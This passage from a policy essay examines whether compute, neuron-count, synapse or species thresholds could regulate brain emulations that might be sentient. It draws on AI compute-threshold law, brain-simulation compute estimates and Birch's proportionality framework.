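Zanichelli and colleagues collect published figures for the compute needed to simulate a neuron, which depends heavily on the type of model. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the most common point neuron, has a single voltage that rises with incoming signals, drifts back towards its resting level, and triggers a spike if it reaches a threshold. Simulating it takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of brain time. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, which takes from a few hundred FLOP per millisecond to well over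 a thousand. Dividing a neuron into compartments multiplies the compute, because each compartment needs its own calculation. The survey's more detailed scenario uses five compartments per neuron.

The table applies the formula to the fly (50 million synapses), the mouse (250 billion) and the human (170 trillion). It assumes 40 FLOP per millisecond for a point neuron, 1,200 for each Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, and ten spikes a second from each neuron. It also assumes ten operations for each delivery through a synapse, which is a guess because researchers have studied the compute needed for synapses much less than for neurons.

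The last column is for a program that recalculates every synapse 10,000 times a second, using two operations each time, whether or not a signal has arrived.

| Brain | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons | Point neurons, with every synapse recalculated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| Mouse | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Human | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |

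All figures are in FLOP per simulated second. The guess about synapses matters little for the five-compartment models, because the neurons account for most of the compute. Tripling the guess would raise the mouse's total by only 11%.

Within each column, the three animals are in the expected order and far apart, but the compute needed for the same animal varies about a hundredfold or more between columns. A mouse model that recalculates every synapse needs a quarter as much compute as a human model that doesn't, although the human has about 1,200 times as many neurons. A regulator setting a compute limit between these two models would have little room for error in any of the assumptions.

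### Estimates for the same brain

Published estimates vary even more. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, later wrote that simulating a fairly simple neuron takes one to ten million operations per second. For a mouse's 70 million neurons, that is 0.07 to 0.7 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). But a footnote in the same essay gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a mouse simulation, at least seven times the top of that range.

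He doesn't explain the difference, but synapses probably account for it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways of running a simulation. In a time-based simulation, the computer updates every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. With 250 billion synapses and two to four operations for each update, a mouse would need 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, the same range as in the footnote. In an event-driven simulation, the computer updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. If a synapse receives ten signals a second, the computer updates it in at most ten of that second's 10,000 steps.

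Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to cut the compute needed to simulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, though less if many neurons fire at once. The low and high estimates for the mouse can therefore both be right. Programs with and without these methods would simulate the same neurons with the same wiring and produce nearly the same spikes, yet a limit of one petaFLOP/s would allow only the event-driven program.

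Some of the variation comes from mistakes. *The case for emulating insect brains* gives two estimates for a fly. The lower one multiplies 135,000 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes a second, which gives about 10⁹ FLOP/s. The higher one, meant to cover more detailed neurons, multiplies that total, rather than the number of neurons, by 1.2 million, the FLOP needed to simulate one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron for a second. The result is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

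That step counts the full computation of a neuron update for every signal that reaches every synapse. The computer needs to update each neuron only once per time step, however many signals arrive, so the computation for neuron updates should be added to the computation for signals. The sum is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, more than 7,000 times lower than the published figure. A regulator who relied on the published figure to exempt flies would also exempt a mouse emulation with five compartments per neuron, because the table's estimate for that mouse is lower.

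Compute estimates vary most because we don't know how much biological detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for a human brain, depending on whether the model uses simple neurons or approaches the detail of individual molecules. The highest figure is a thousand trillion times the lowest, whereas a human has about 285 million times as many neurons as a worm.

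A compute limit based on "a mouse brain" would depend on which kind of mouse model the regulator had in mind, because the field has no agreed level of detail for brain simulations. Nobody expects to simulate a brain molecule by molecule soon, though. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even the best hardware can follow individual atoms for only a few millionths of a second, and they doubt that anyone could simulate a single neuron this way for a useful length of time.

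### Fewer neurons, more computing

Two recent simulations show that compute is a poor guide to neuron counts. Feng and colleagues report that CerebroSim ran at 24.44 petaFLOP/s, and they quote an estimate of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the Fugaku mouse cortex simulation. CerebroSim has about 9,500 times as many neurons and 3,800 times as many synapses as the Fugaku model, but it ran at only 3.3 times the computing rate.

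These figures are per second of computer time, not per second of brain time. Multiplying a model's computing rate by its slowdown (the seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain time) gives a fairer comparison. *Simulation of How Brain Works*, a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), reports that the Fugaku program took about 32 seconds to simulate one second. If that figure and the estimated rate describe the same run, the model needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per simulated second, more than ten times the table's estimate for a complete human brain of point neurons. By the same arithmetic, one neuron in the Fugaku model needs more than twice as much compute as a whole fly brain of point neurons.

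The same correction isn't possible for CerebroSim because its slowdown is unknown. A rule based on computation per simulated second would have to require laboratories to report both the slowdown and the computing rate.

This comparison partly favours compute. If experience depends on the cortex, the Fugaku model is a more serious candidate for having it than the human-scale simulations. A neuron count ranks the model far below them, but the corrected compute figure probably ranks it above them, because compute reflects detail inside the neurons that neuron and synapse counts leave out.

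But a wasteful program uses more compute than an efficient one that simulates the same brain, and nobody thinks the waste makes suffering more likely. The fly models, which copy the most measured wiring, also need the least compute. Schons writes that consumer gaming hardware can handle them, and that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. That chip could run six simple worm emulations at once, so no workable compute limit could cover one.

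### Speed, total and memory

A compute limit might restrict how fast a laboratory computes, how many operations it performs in total, or how much memory it uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on AI regulation, illustrates the difference between speed and total with the Nvidia A100, a graphics chip that can perform up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

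A laboratory can meet a limit on computation per second by running its model more slowly. A mouse brain model with five compartments per neuron needs 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run in real time, which would exceed a limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At a fifth of that speed, it needs 0.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and complies. Every neuron still fires at the same moment of simulated time. If the mouse can suffer, a minute of its pain takes five minutes to compute, and there is no obvious reason to think it is any less painful.

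The biggest models already run slowly for technical reasons. A limit on computing speed would have understated the compute the Digital Brain used per simulated second by a factor of 65 to 119.

A limit on total operations avoids this, because slowing a model down doesn't reduce the number it needs. It also adds up copies, which a limit on neurons per model doesn't. By the table's figures, running 2,600 point-neuron flies for an hour takes as many operations as running one point-neuron mouse for the same time. Counting copies would help with Metzinger's worry about a suffering explosion, though a limit on total operations gives small brains little weight. About 1.9 million flies would need as many operations as one human, though only 614,000 are needed to match a human's neuron count.

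Copies may also become cheap. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP of AI training costs about $7 million. At that price, simulating a mouse brain with point neurons for a year of brain time would cost about $600. Brain simulations use hardware far less efficiently than AI training does, but even if they were a hundred times less efficient, the cost would be about $60,000. If anyone managed to build a faithful mouse emulation, a limit on total compute would be one of the few things stopping a well-funded company from running thousands of copies.

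However, a limit on total compute is poorly suited to protecting individual simulated animals. Simulating one minute of that mouse takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which the A100 could in theory perform in under six seconds. A laboratory could therefore run a very painful test without approaching any limit meant for mass production.

Memory measures the model itself more closely than compute does, since a model needs about the same memory whether it runs quickly or slowly. Memory is also the tighter constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer from the early 2000s, with today's El Capitan in California. Processing speed rose about 42,400-fold, but memory only about 540-fold.

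Schons estimates that simulating a human brain in real time needs 10 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP is 1,000 petaFLOP) and one to three petabytes of memory. El Capitan has 1.74 exaFLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes, so in principle it could hold the model and run it at about a sixth of real speed, if its processors could exchange data quickly enough. A compute limit set at the speed needed for real time would not cover a computer that could run the same simulation more slowly. A memory limit could also miss capable computers, because CerebroSim's method of regenerating synapses cuts memory use by doing more computing.

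A rule also has to say whether it counts the operations a computer performs or the operations it could perform. The 18,432 computers on which Feng and colleagues ran CerebroSim have a theoretical peak of about 2.2 exaFLOP/s, but the simulation reached only 24.44 petaFLOP/s because brain simulations spend much of their time waiting for data. An inspector who looked only at the hardware would overestimate the computing done about ninetyfold.

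### Brain-like chips and better software

Neuromorphic chips use ideas from the brain, such as doing work only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Hala Point, a machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the US that uses Intel's neuromorphic chips and can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is sixteen times as many neurons as a mouse has but about half as many synapses.

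Neuromorphic chips are hard to fit into a rule about floating-point operations (FLOP). Many of them use integer arithmetic, so an inspector who counted only FLOP would record little or nothing. Heim and Koessler write about "operations" in general, partly because they expect that AI training might move away from floating-point arithmetic. That wording would cover most neuromorphic chips, but not designs that imitate a neuron with an analogue electrical circuit, because the circuit does no arithmetic to count.

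Neuromorphic chips could make the measure misleading in another way. Integrated information theory might rate an emulation as more conscious on a machine with a separate physical circuit for each neuron than on an ordinary computer. If a laboratory moved a fly emulation from a graphics chip to such a machine, the emulation's operation count would fall even though, under the theory, there would be more reason to worry that it was conscious.

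With event-driven software, the compute needed depends on how active the brain is. If the neurons in the point-neuron mouse fired 7 times a second, the simulation would need about 2.0 × 10¹³ FLOP per simulated second. At 30 times a second, it would need 7.8 × 10¹³. A model in the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would therefore use more compute than a calm one, although Sandberg thinks a brain in that state probably isn't conscious. The regulator couldn't calculate the exact compute before the run, because nobody would know the firing rate yet.

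### What AI law counts

Compute thresholds for AI apply to training, the process of adjusting a model's settings, or parameters, on large amounts of data until it performs well. The EU AI Act, one of the two main examples Heim and Koessler describe, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

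In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters above a certain speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller set of data) towards the total.

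The thresholds apply only to training. The table below shows how long a laboratory could run each brain model before reaching the EU figure if the operations used to run it also counted.

| Model | FLOP per simulated second | Brain time before 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, point neurons | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 30 million years |
| Mouse, point neurons | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 11,400 years |
| Mouse, round figure | 10¹⁴ | 3,200 years |
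| Mouse, every synapse recalculated | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 63 years |
| Human, point neurons | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 16 years |
| Human, five compartments | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 7 months |
| Human, every synapse recalculated | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 34 days |

A mouse lives for two or three years, so even the most compute-intensive mouse model in the table could run for more than twenty mouse lifetimes before reaching the threshold. The California threshold would allow ten times as long. The thresholds would only start to matter for human emulations, which would raise concern even without a compute threshold.

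The EU rule also covers only general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It would not cover a mouse emulation, however much compute the emulation used. It might cover a human emulation that could do office work, though no regulator has had to decide.

### Emulations are scanned, not trained

The larger problem with training thresholds is that brain emulations need little or no training in this sense. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides building one into two tasks. The first is scanning a brain to record which neurons connect to which and how strongly, which the post compares to knowing the parameters of an artificial network. The second is working out the rules by which neurons compute and change over time.

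Training a language model takes a lot of computing because its parameters start out random and the computer has to adjust them many times before they are useful. Evolution and experience have already done the equivalent work in an animal's brain, and a scan copies the result. A perfect mouse emulation could therefore use almost no training compute.

The virtual rat shows the opposite problem. Its builders trained its network and copied nothing from a rat's brain, so any training threshold low enough to cover brain models would be more likely to apply to it than to a faithful copy of a rat's brain.

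The wiring diagrams that scans currently produce don't show how strongly each synapse acts. Modellers fill such gaps by adjusting the model until it matches recordings of real neurons, which they call fitting. They used to do this by manual trial and error, but some now use genetic algorithms, which try many sets of values and combine the best ones. Zanichelli and colleagues report growing interest in simulators that allow gradient descent, the method AI companies use for training. This method calculates how each setting contributed to the error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Fitting a whole brain this way would look a lot like training, and a regulator could reasonably count the compute towards a threshold.

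Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate the compute needed for fitting, because it depends on the model, the data and the method. A rough calculation suggests that fitting wouldn't bring a mouse model to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If a laboratory fits the five-compartment mouse model to an hour of recorded activity, and calculating the adjustments triples the compute needed to run the model, one pass through the recording would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The laboratory could make about two million passes before reaching the threshold. With the most compute-intensive human model in the table, it would reach the threshold after only about 270 passes.

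An emulation also depends on computing done before anyone builds the model, including training and running the neural networks that trace neurons in microscope images. The EU Act's explanatory text says the compute total should include activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as generating artificial training data. It isn't clear whether tracing neurons would count. If it did, the total would mostly reflect the size of the scan and the quality of the tracing software. Better software might make an emulation more faithful while lowering its official compute.

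### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the most careful case for compute thresholds in AI, and much of it concerns practical advantages. Companies can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing how the model works. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so the thresholds mainly burden organisations that can afford to comply.

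Some of these advantages carry over to emulations. A laboratory that knew its neuron model, synapse count and software could estimate beforehand how much computing a run would need, at least to within a factor of about four, because firing rates differ. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing the laboratory had used, but would probably need the laboratory to say that the program was simulating a mouse brain. Tying the rule to cost would spare small laboratories and hobbyists, but it would also miss the fly models they run.

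Two of their other arguments don't carry over to brain emulation. The first is that a training compute threshold is hard to evade, because a company that uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable model. But a laboratory that switches a brain simulation to event-driven software can cut its compute a hundredfold and still simulate the same brain.

The other argument is that training compute tracks risk. More training usually lowers a model's error, lower error usually brings more capability, and more capability usually means more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these links is perfect, and the AI researcher Sara Hooker doubts that compute tracks risk well at all. But researchers have measured the first link many times, and call the regularities they found scaling laws. Heim and Koessler say that training compute would become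 less useful if these laws stopped holding. No one has measured a similar relationship between the compute used to simulate a brain and sentience, and there is no agreed test of sentience.

Even for AI, they want a compute threshold to work as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. Compute alone shouldn't determine which safety measures a company must eventually take. A few precautions can start when a model crosses the threshold, but the company should be able to drop them if tests show that they aren't needed. A crude measure should have lighter, more provisional consequences than a precise one. They point to similar thresholds in other laws, such as the EU's requirement that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users assess their risks.

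For emulations, this advice would rule out a law that banned every brain model above some number of FLOP or declared every model below it safe. Requiring laboratories to notify a regulator would be easier to defend. For example, a law could require anyone whose brain model uses more than 10¹³ FLOP per simulated second to register it and describe what it copies. That would cover every mouse model in the tables above and the Fugaku mouse cortex. The paperwork would take a laboratory perhaps a day.

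The notification rule would still miss every fly in the table, and this is where the comparison with AI is weakest. Heim and Koessler can accept a filter that misses small AI models because most are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Emulations below 10¹³ FLOP would include those of the adult insects that Birch counts as sentience candidates, and being below the threshold would be no reason to think they were safe.

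Regulators would also have to keep revising the threshold. For AI, Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower it, because more efficient training methods make smaller amounts of compute more dangerous, and reasons to raise it, because falling prices let more small companies reach it. For emulations, better software lets laboratories run the same brain with fewer operations, so a limit meant to cover mice would have to keep falling even though mouse brains stay the same size. More detailed models need more compute. Simulating a fly in as much detail as the Fugaku neurons could take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per simulated second, well over a hundred times as much as the point-neuron mouse. A limit low enough to cover efficient mouse emulations would therefore also cover detailed fly emulations, while still missing simple fly emulations.

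## Would a combined rule do better than size or species alone?

A compute limit misses simple fly emulations, and so does any neuron limit set above the number of neurons in a fly's brain. A species rule fails on other models, such as those that mix mouse and human circuits. If the rules fail on different models, a combination could cover more models than any single rule.

The table applies four rules to nine models. The limits are one million neurons, 200 million synapses and 10¹³ FLOP per simulated second. The species rule covers any model that copies most brain regions of an adult animal that Birch counts as a sentience candidate. Every model except the last is assumed to be a faithful emulation built from point neurons. "Miss" and "false alarm" mark verdicts that would be wrong if Birch's list is right.

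| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Compute | Species | Main dispute behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt | Whether 302 neurons can be enough |
| Fruit fly | exempt (likely miss) | exempt (likely miss) | exempt (likely miss) | review | Whether experience needs a cortex |
| Honeybee | exempt (likely miss) | review | exempt (likely miss) | review | Same as the fly |
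| Zebrafish larva | exempt (possible miss) | probably exempt (possible miss) | exempt (possible miss) | exempt (possible miss) | When a young fish starts to feel |
| Octopus | review | review | review | review | Same as the fly |
| Mouse | review | review | review | review | Whether software can feel |
| Mouse without its cerebellum | review | review | review | review | Same as the mouse |
| The same model plus 30 million human neurons | review | review | review | exempt (likely miss) | Same as the mouse |
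| Human-scale simulation with mostly random wiring | review (false alarm) | review (false alarm) | review (false alarm) | exempt | Whether random wiring could support feeling |

Some entries are estimates. A honeybee would have roughly 375 to 900 million synapses if it has as many synapses per neuron as a fly. Textbooks usually give an octopus about 500 million neurons. Two-thirds of them are in its arms, but a model of the brain alone would still be far over the neuron limit. A model of the mouse brain without its cerebellum would still be over the compute limit unless the cerebellum holds nearly two-thirds of a mouse's synapses, which is unlikely.

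The neuron and compute limits are wrong in the same cases. The synapse limit does slightly better because it covers the honeybee, but it would also stop a model of less than half a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A neuron limit as low as a million is harder to evade by pruning than the 50-million limit, because a laboratory would have to remove more than 98% of a mouse's neurons to get under the lower limit.

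The species rule looks best partly because it comes from Birch's list, which is also the standard used to judge it. If insects feel nothing, the species rule wrongly flags the fly and the honeybee, and the neuron limit classifies both correctly.

The insect verdicts are also less certain than the mouse verdict because they depend on two disputed claims: that insects feel something, and that an emulation can feel what the animal feels. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year's work on the subject, summarises an argument by the philosopher Ned Block that views on which AI systems can be conscious tend to conflict with views on which simple animals can be. If the first claim had a 40% chance of being true, the second had a 30% chance, and the two were independent, a fly emulation would have a 12% chance of feeling something. If Block is right, the chance would be lower. A mouse emulation's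 chance would stay near 30%, since few people doubt that mice feel.

Those percentages are invented, but Birch accepts the general point. He told 80,000 Hours that a living animal is more likely to be sentient than a software copy of it, but that the copy could still be a candidate for sentience. A 12% chance of suffering would justify requiring some paperwork.

### Joining the measures

Regulators can combine two triggers in two ways. They can review a model if it meets either one, which reduces misses and adds false alarms, or only if it meets both, which does the reverse. If two rules miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the sentient models, and their errors are independent, requiring only one trigger leaves a share of

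*m*₁ × *m*₂

Two rules that each miss a third of cases would together miss a ninth if their misses were independent. Combining neuron counts with compute does much worse, because the two rise and fall together. In the table, the two rules miss the same models.

Neuron count and species are a better pair. The species rule covers the fly and the honeybee, and the neuron limit covers the mouse with human circuits, which leaves only the zebrafish larva as a possible miss. However, the pair raises a false alarm on the human-scale simulation, which the species rule alone would avoid. That is acceptable if the trigger leads to a review, as in the advice that compute should serve only as a first filter for AI models, but much harder to accept if it leads to a ban.

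The species of the source brain would then set a presumption, as in Sandberg's wording, which the laboratory could rebut with evidence. To keep this workable for hobbyists, regulators could rule once on each model instead of on each person who runs it.

The rule could require biological detail as a second condition, so that the presumption applies only to models that copy enough of the animal. The obvious candidate is the 2025 survey's list of requirements for a minimal brain emulation. That condition would exclude the human-scale simulation, because nobody measured its wiring. It would also exclude the 2024 fly model, because the list includes varied cell types and the model's neurons all have the same electrical properties.

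But the list also asks for roughly all of the animal's neurons, so the mouse without its cerebellum wouldn't qualify either. A laboratory could escape review by omitting one listed feature, and an emulation with a missing part isn't necessarily better off. Linssen and Koene warn that low-detail human emulations might develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature, because of their designers' choices. They offer no evidence, and nobody could have any yet, but the possibility is a reason to give low-detail emulations a shorter review rather than none.

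The kind of detail the regulator checks also matters. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* compares twelve landmark simulations on ten biological features, and finds that they model connections well but that researchers have done little to check how the simulations behave. A condition based on connections would therefore take effect years before one based on behaviour.

### Acting before the technology arrives

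Birch's run-ahead principle is that the rules on sentient AI should always be stricter than current technology alone would justify, because regulators should also consider how the technology could credibly develop. Laws take years to pass, and a breakthrough may come without warning. He compares the first artificial sentience candidate to the atomic bomb, which surprised everyone outside the Manhattan Project.

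Zanichelli and colleagues think it increasingly plausible that someone will faithfully capture a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, a bee's or a small fish's, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars at most. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, which announced their survey, adds that neuroscientists are already collecting enough data to emulate larval zebrafish and fruit flies. These are optimistic views from people who work in the field, and the same survey notes that nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism neuron by neuron. If they are roughly right, a million-neuron limit would exempt the animals whose brains will be emulated first.

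The principle supports setting a rule early, but it doesn't justify setting the threshold below the smallest animal of concern. For neuron counts, there are two separate reasons for a threshold that low. Counts of the fly's neurons differ by tens of thousands, so a threshold of 130,000 would sometimes exclude it, and nobody knows how small a brain can be and still feel.

If regulators set the threshold at 10,000 neurons to leave a wide margin for counting errors, it would clearly cover the fly. It would also cover any model of more than about a twelfth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which would include a good deal of ordinary neuroscience research. It would probably still exclude the smallest wasps, which are on Birch's list because they are adult insects. A list of species would cover the wasps and need no margin for counting errors.

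Birch concedes that a rule this broad is defensible only if it requires little. His example is a code of practice for the whole AI industry. A version for brain modelling might require a one-page notice for models above 10,000 neurons, and more only if the source animal is a sentience candidate or the model is very large.

### What would be proportionate?

Birch argues that the measures a rule requires should be proportionate. Under his proposal, experts would decide whether a system is a sentience candidate and estimate how much each proposed measure would reduce the risk. A panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens would then use four tests to judge whether the measures are proportionate.

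The first is permissibility in principle, meaning the measure fits the law and the public's basic values. Limits on brain models would probably pass. Birch points out that restricting research may delay medical advances, but that this doesn't violate anyone's right to life.

The second criterion is adequacy. A measure must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if no measure can, reduce it as much as any permissible alternative would. If the panel gives weight to the risk to emulated insects, the million-neuron limit is inadequate because it doesn't cover fly emulations, while a species rule does.

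The third test, reasonable necessity, rules out measures that impose greater burdens than adequacy requires. Birch's example is the EU's 2018 ban on three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies, which did not cover other synthetic pesticides. A ban on emulating candidates would fail this test if licences would control the risk equally well. Birch told 80,000 Hours that outlawing brain emulation would be a mistake, because emulation might replace experiments on animals that are clearly sentient.

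The last test is consistency with how society handles similar risks, and it is the hardest one for a combined rule to pass. A European laboratory can injure living flies without authorisation, so it is odd to require a review before it simulates one. Birch allows breaks with precedent if someone can justify them, and there is some justification here, because a laboratory can easily run ten thousand copies of an emulated fly. But that supports a limit on copies more than a review of the first emulation. The more natural conclusion from this inconsistency is that the rules for living insects are too weak.

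Consistency is another reason not to use size alone. Researchers plan to grow brain organoids with about 10 million neurons, which Birch compares to ten bee brains. He doesn't regard current organoids as candidates because they are isolated pieces of tissue with no working brainstem, but he thinks their small size is a poor reason to rule them out. A board that stopped software models at a million neurons would have to explain why it allowed living human tissue with ten times as many.

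Together, the principle and the tests favour a low threshold with light duties. To run ahead of the technology, the rule should cover flies now, before anyone has a good emulation of one. While the models are this poor, asking for more than notice and a short review would be hard to justify as reasonably necessary.

### Could a regulator use Linssen and Koene's tests?

Reviewers need something to examine once the model is running. Linssen and Koene designed their functional tests for builders, who must trade accuracy against computing resources in every choice, from the number of compartments in a neuron to the number of bits that store each synapse.

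Their first group of tests measures network activity by how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how closely the firing of different neurons is correlated and how complex the response to a stimulus is. A regulator could use these tests directly to check a laboratory's claim that its model is too unlike the animal to worry about, without sending the model any damage signals.

The regulator would have to repeat the tests with different time steps. A simulation moves forward in small steps, and if they are too long, neurons start to fire in unison in a way not seen in real brains. The effect fades as the steps get shorter, though halving the step roughly doubles the computation. Without a second run, a laboratory could present a seizure caused by long time steps as proof that its model is a poor copy of a brain.

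The second group, the tests of behaviour, is much less useful. Most are standard psychological tests for humans, such as sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing or naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A mouse emulation could run a maze, but to learn much about pain, a regulator would need the criteria scientists use for crabs and octopuses.

Incentives are the bigger problem, because a company selling emulations wants a high score, whereas a laboratory trying to avoid review wants a low one. A language model may imitate the signs of sentience, but the risk with an emulation is that a developer could remove them by disconnecting a circuit or giving the model a clumsy body. Birch makes a related point about organoids joined to muscle, which may fail to show signs of sentience only because they control the muscle poorly. So a regulator should let a failed test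 shorten a review only if the laboratory discloses every change it made to the model before the test.

Linssen and Koene say that passing even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient to show fidelity, and that there is no agreement on which capacity gives an emulation moral status. They recommend checking that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Regulators could start doing this now with living flies and mice, before there is an emulation to test.

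### Objections

A combined rule is more complicated than a rule based on size or species alone. An inspector would need to know the source species, the regions included, where the wiring came from, and the type and number of neurons. A laboratory knows all of this before it runs anything, so the facts are easy to collect but harder to interpret. People could dispute what "most regions" and "mainly from one animal" mean, and a laboratory with good lawyers would have an advantage over a graduate student in those disputes.

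Discretion also worries people because few understand brain models well enough to review one, and many of those who do build such models themselves. Birch's citizens' panels are meant to dilute their influence. He took part as an expert in a public panel on gene-edited farm animals, and expected its members to repeat the experts' opinions. Instead, they questioned the claim that gene editing would improve animal welfare, which the experts had largely accepted. This is one panel, described by a supporter of panels, but it suggests that lay reviewers would do more than approve what experts tell them.

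A combined rule would burden research mostly through delay. Birch would like a single board to consider organoid and animal experiments together, so that it can ask whether one could replace the other. It would make sense for the same board to review emulations too. If a laboratory then proposed to injure fifty mice, the reviewers would know which parts of the study a simulation could do. Reviewing emulations might therefore save some animals as well as delay some projects.

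The objection that there is no agreed test of sentience has no full answer. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (May 2026) recommended that regulators, funders, tissue banks and journal editors develop a shared definition of sentience for organoids and similar models, so that field still lacks even an agreed definition. Birch doubts that a definitive test will ever exist. A combined rule can start without one, because the trigger depends on evidence about the animal, and the tests only affect what happens afterwards. But a board will eventually have to guess when it decides whether a particular emulation may be hurt.

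### The case for one crude line

Some people would give up the extra accuracy of a combined rule for one that anyone can check. With a single cutoff, a student can tell whether the rule applies, a journal editor can enforce it, and two countries can agree on it without agreeing about insects. Once the cutoff is in law, people have nothing to lobby over unless someone proposes changing it.

Embryo research offers a precedent. Many countries forbid scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Birch treats human fetuses as sentience candidates only from the start of the second trimester, about ten weeks later, so the rule leaves a large margin. He says a much longer limit would still be proportionate if the rule's main purpose were to protect sentient beings. The 14-day limit has lasted because it is clear and because its supporters have other reasons for it, but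 it also prevents research that could safely have continued past day 14.

The limit in days for human embryos is a weaker precedent for a limit on neuron counts than it seems. Human embryos all develop along the same path, so a given number of days corresponds to nearly the same stage in each one, whereas a million neurons could be a small piece of cortex or a bee's entire brain. Birch also contrasts sentience with dangerous driving, which governments understand well enough to set legal limits on.

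Crude categories can also do harm when people treat them as facts about who can feel. Doctors have long sorted unresponsive patients into "vegetative" and "minimally conscious", and specialists who rechecked the diagnoses found that around 40% were wrong. Kate Bainbridge, who spent about five months unresponsive after a brain inflammation, later described the pain of having her airway suctioned by staff who presumed she felt nothing. Birch wants clinicians to drop the categories and assess each patient. People could likewise presume that a model just under a neuron limit feels nothing because the rule exempts it.

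If regulators still want a single rule, they could base it on where a model's wiring comes from. Anyone who builds a model from a map of a whole animal's brain would have to register it, whatever the species and however many neurons they later remove. This would cover the first eight models in the table, including the one with human circuits, and exempt the human-scale simulation and the cube of mouse cortex. Inspectors would only have to check whether the wiring came from such a map. The rule would also cover worm models and every fly model connected to a video game, so registration would have to be nearly free, and it would miss an emulation whose builders inferred the wiring in some other way.
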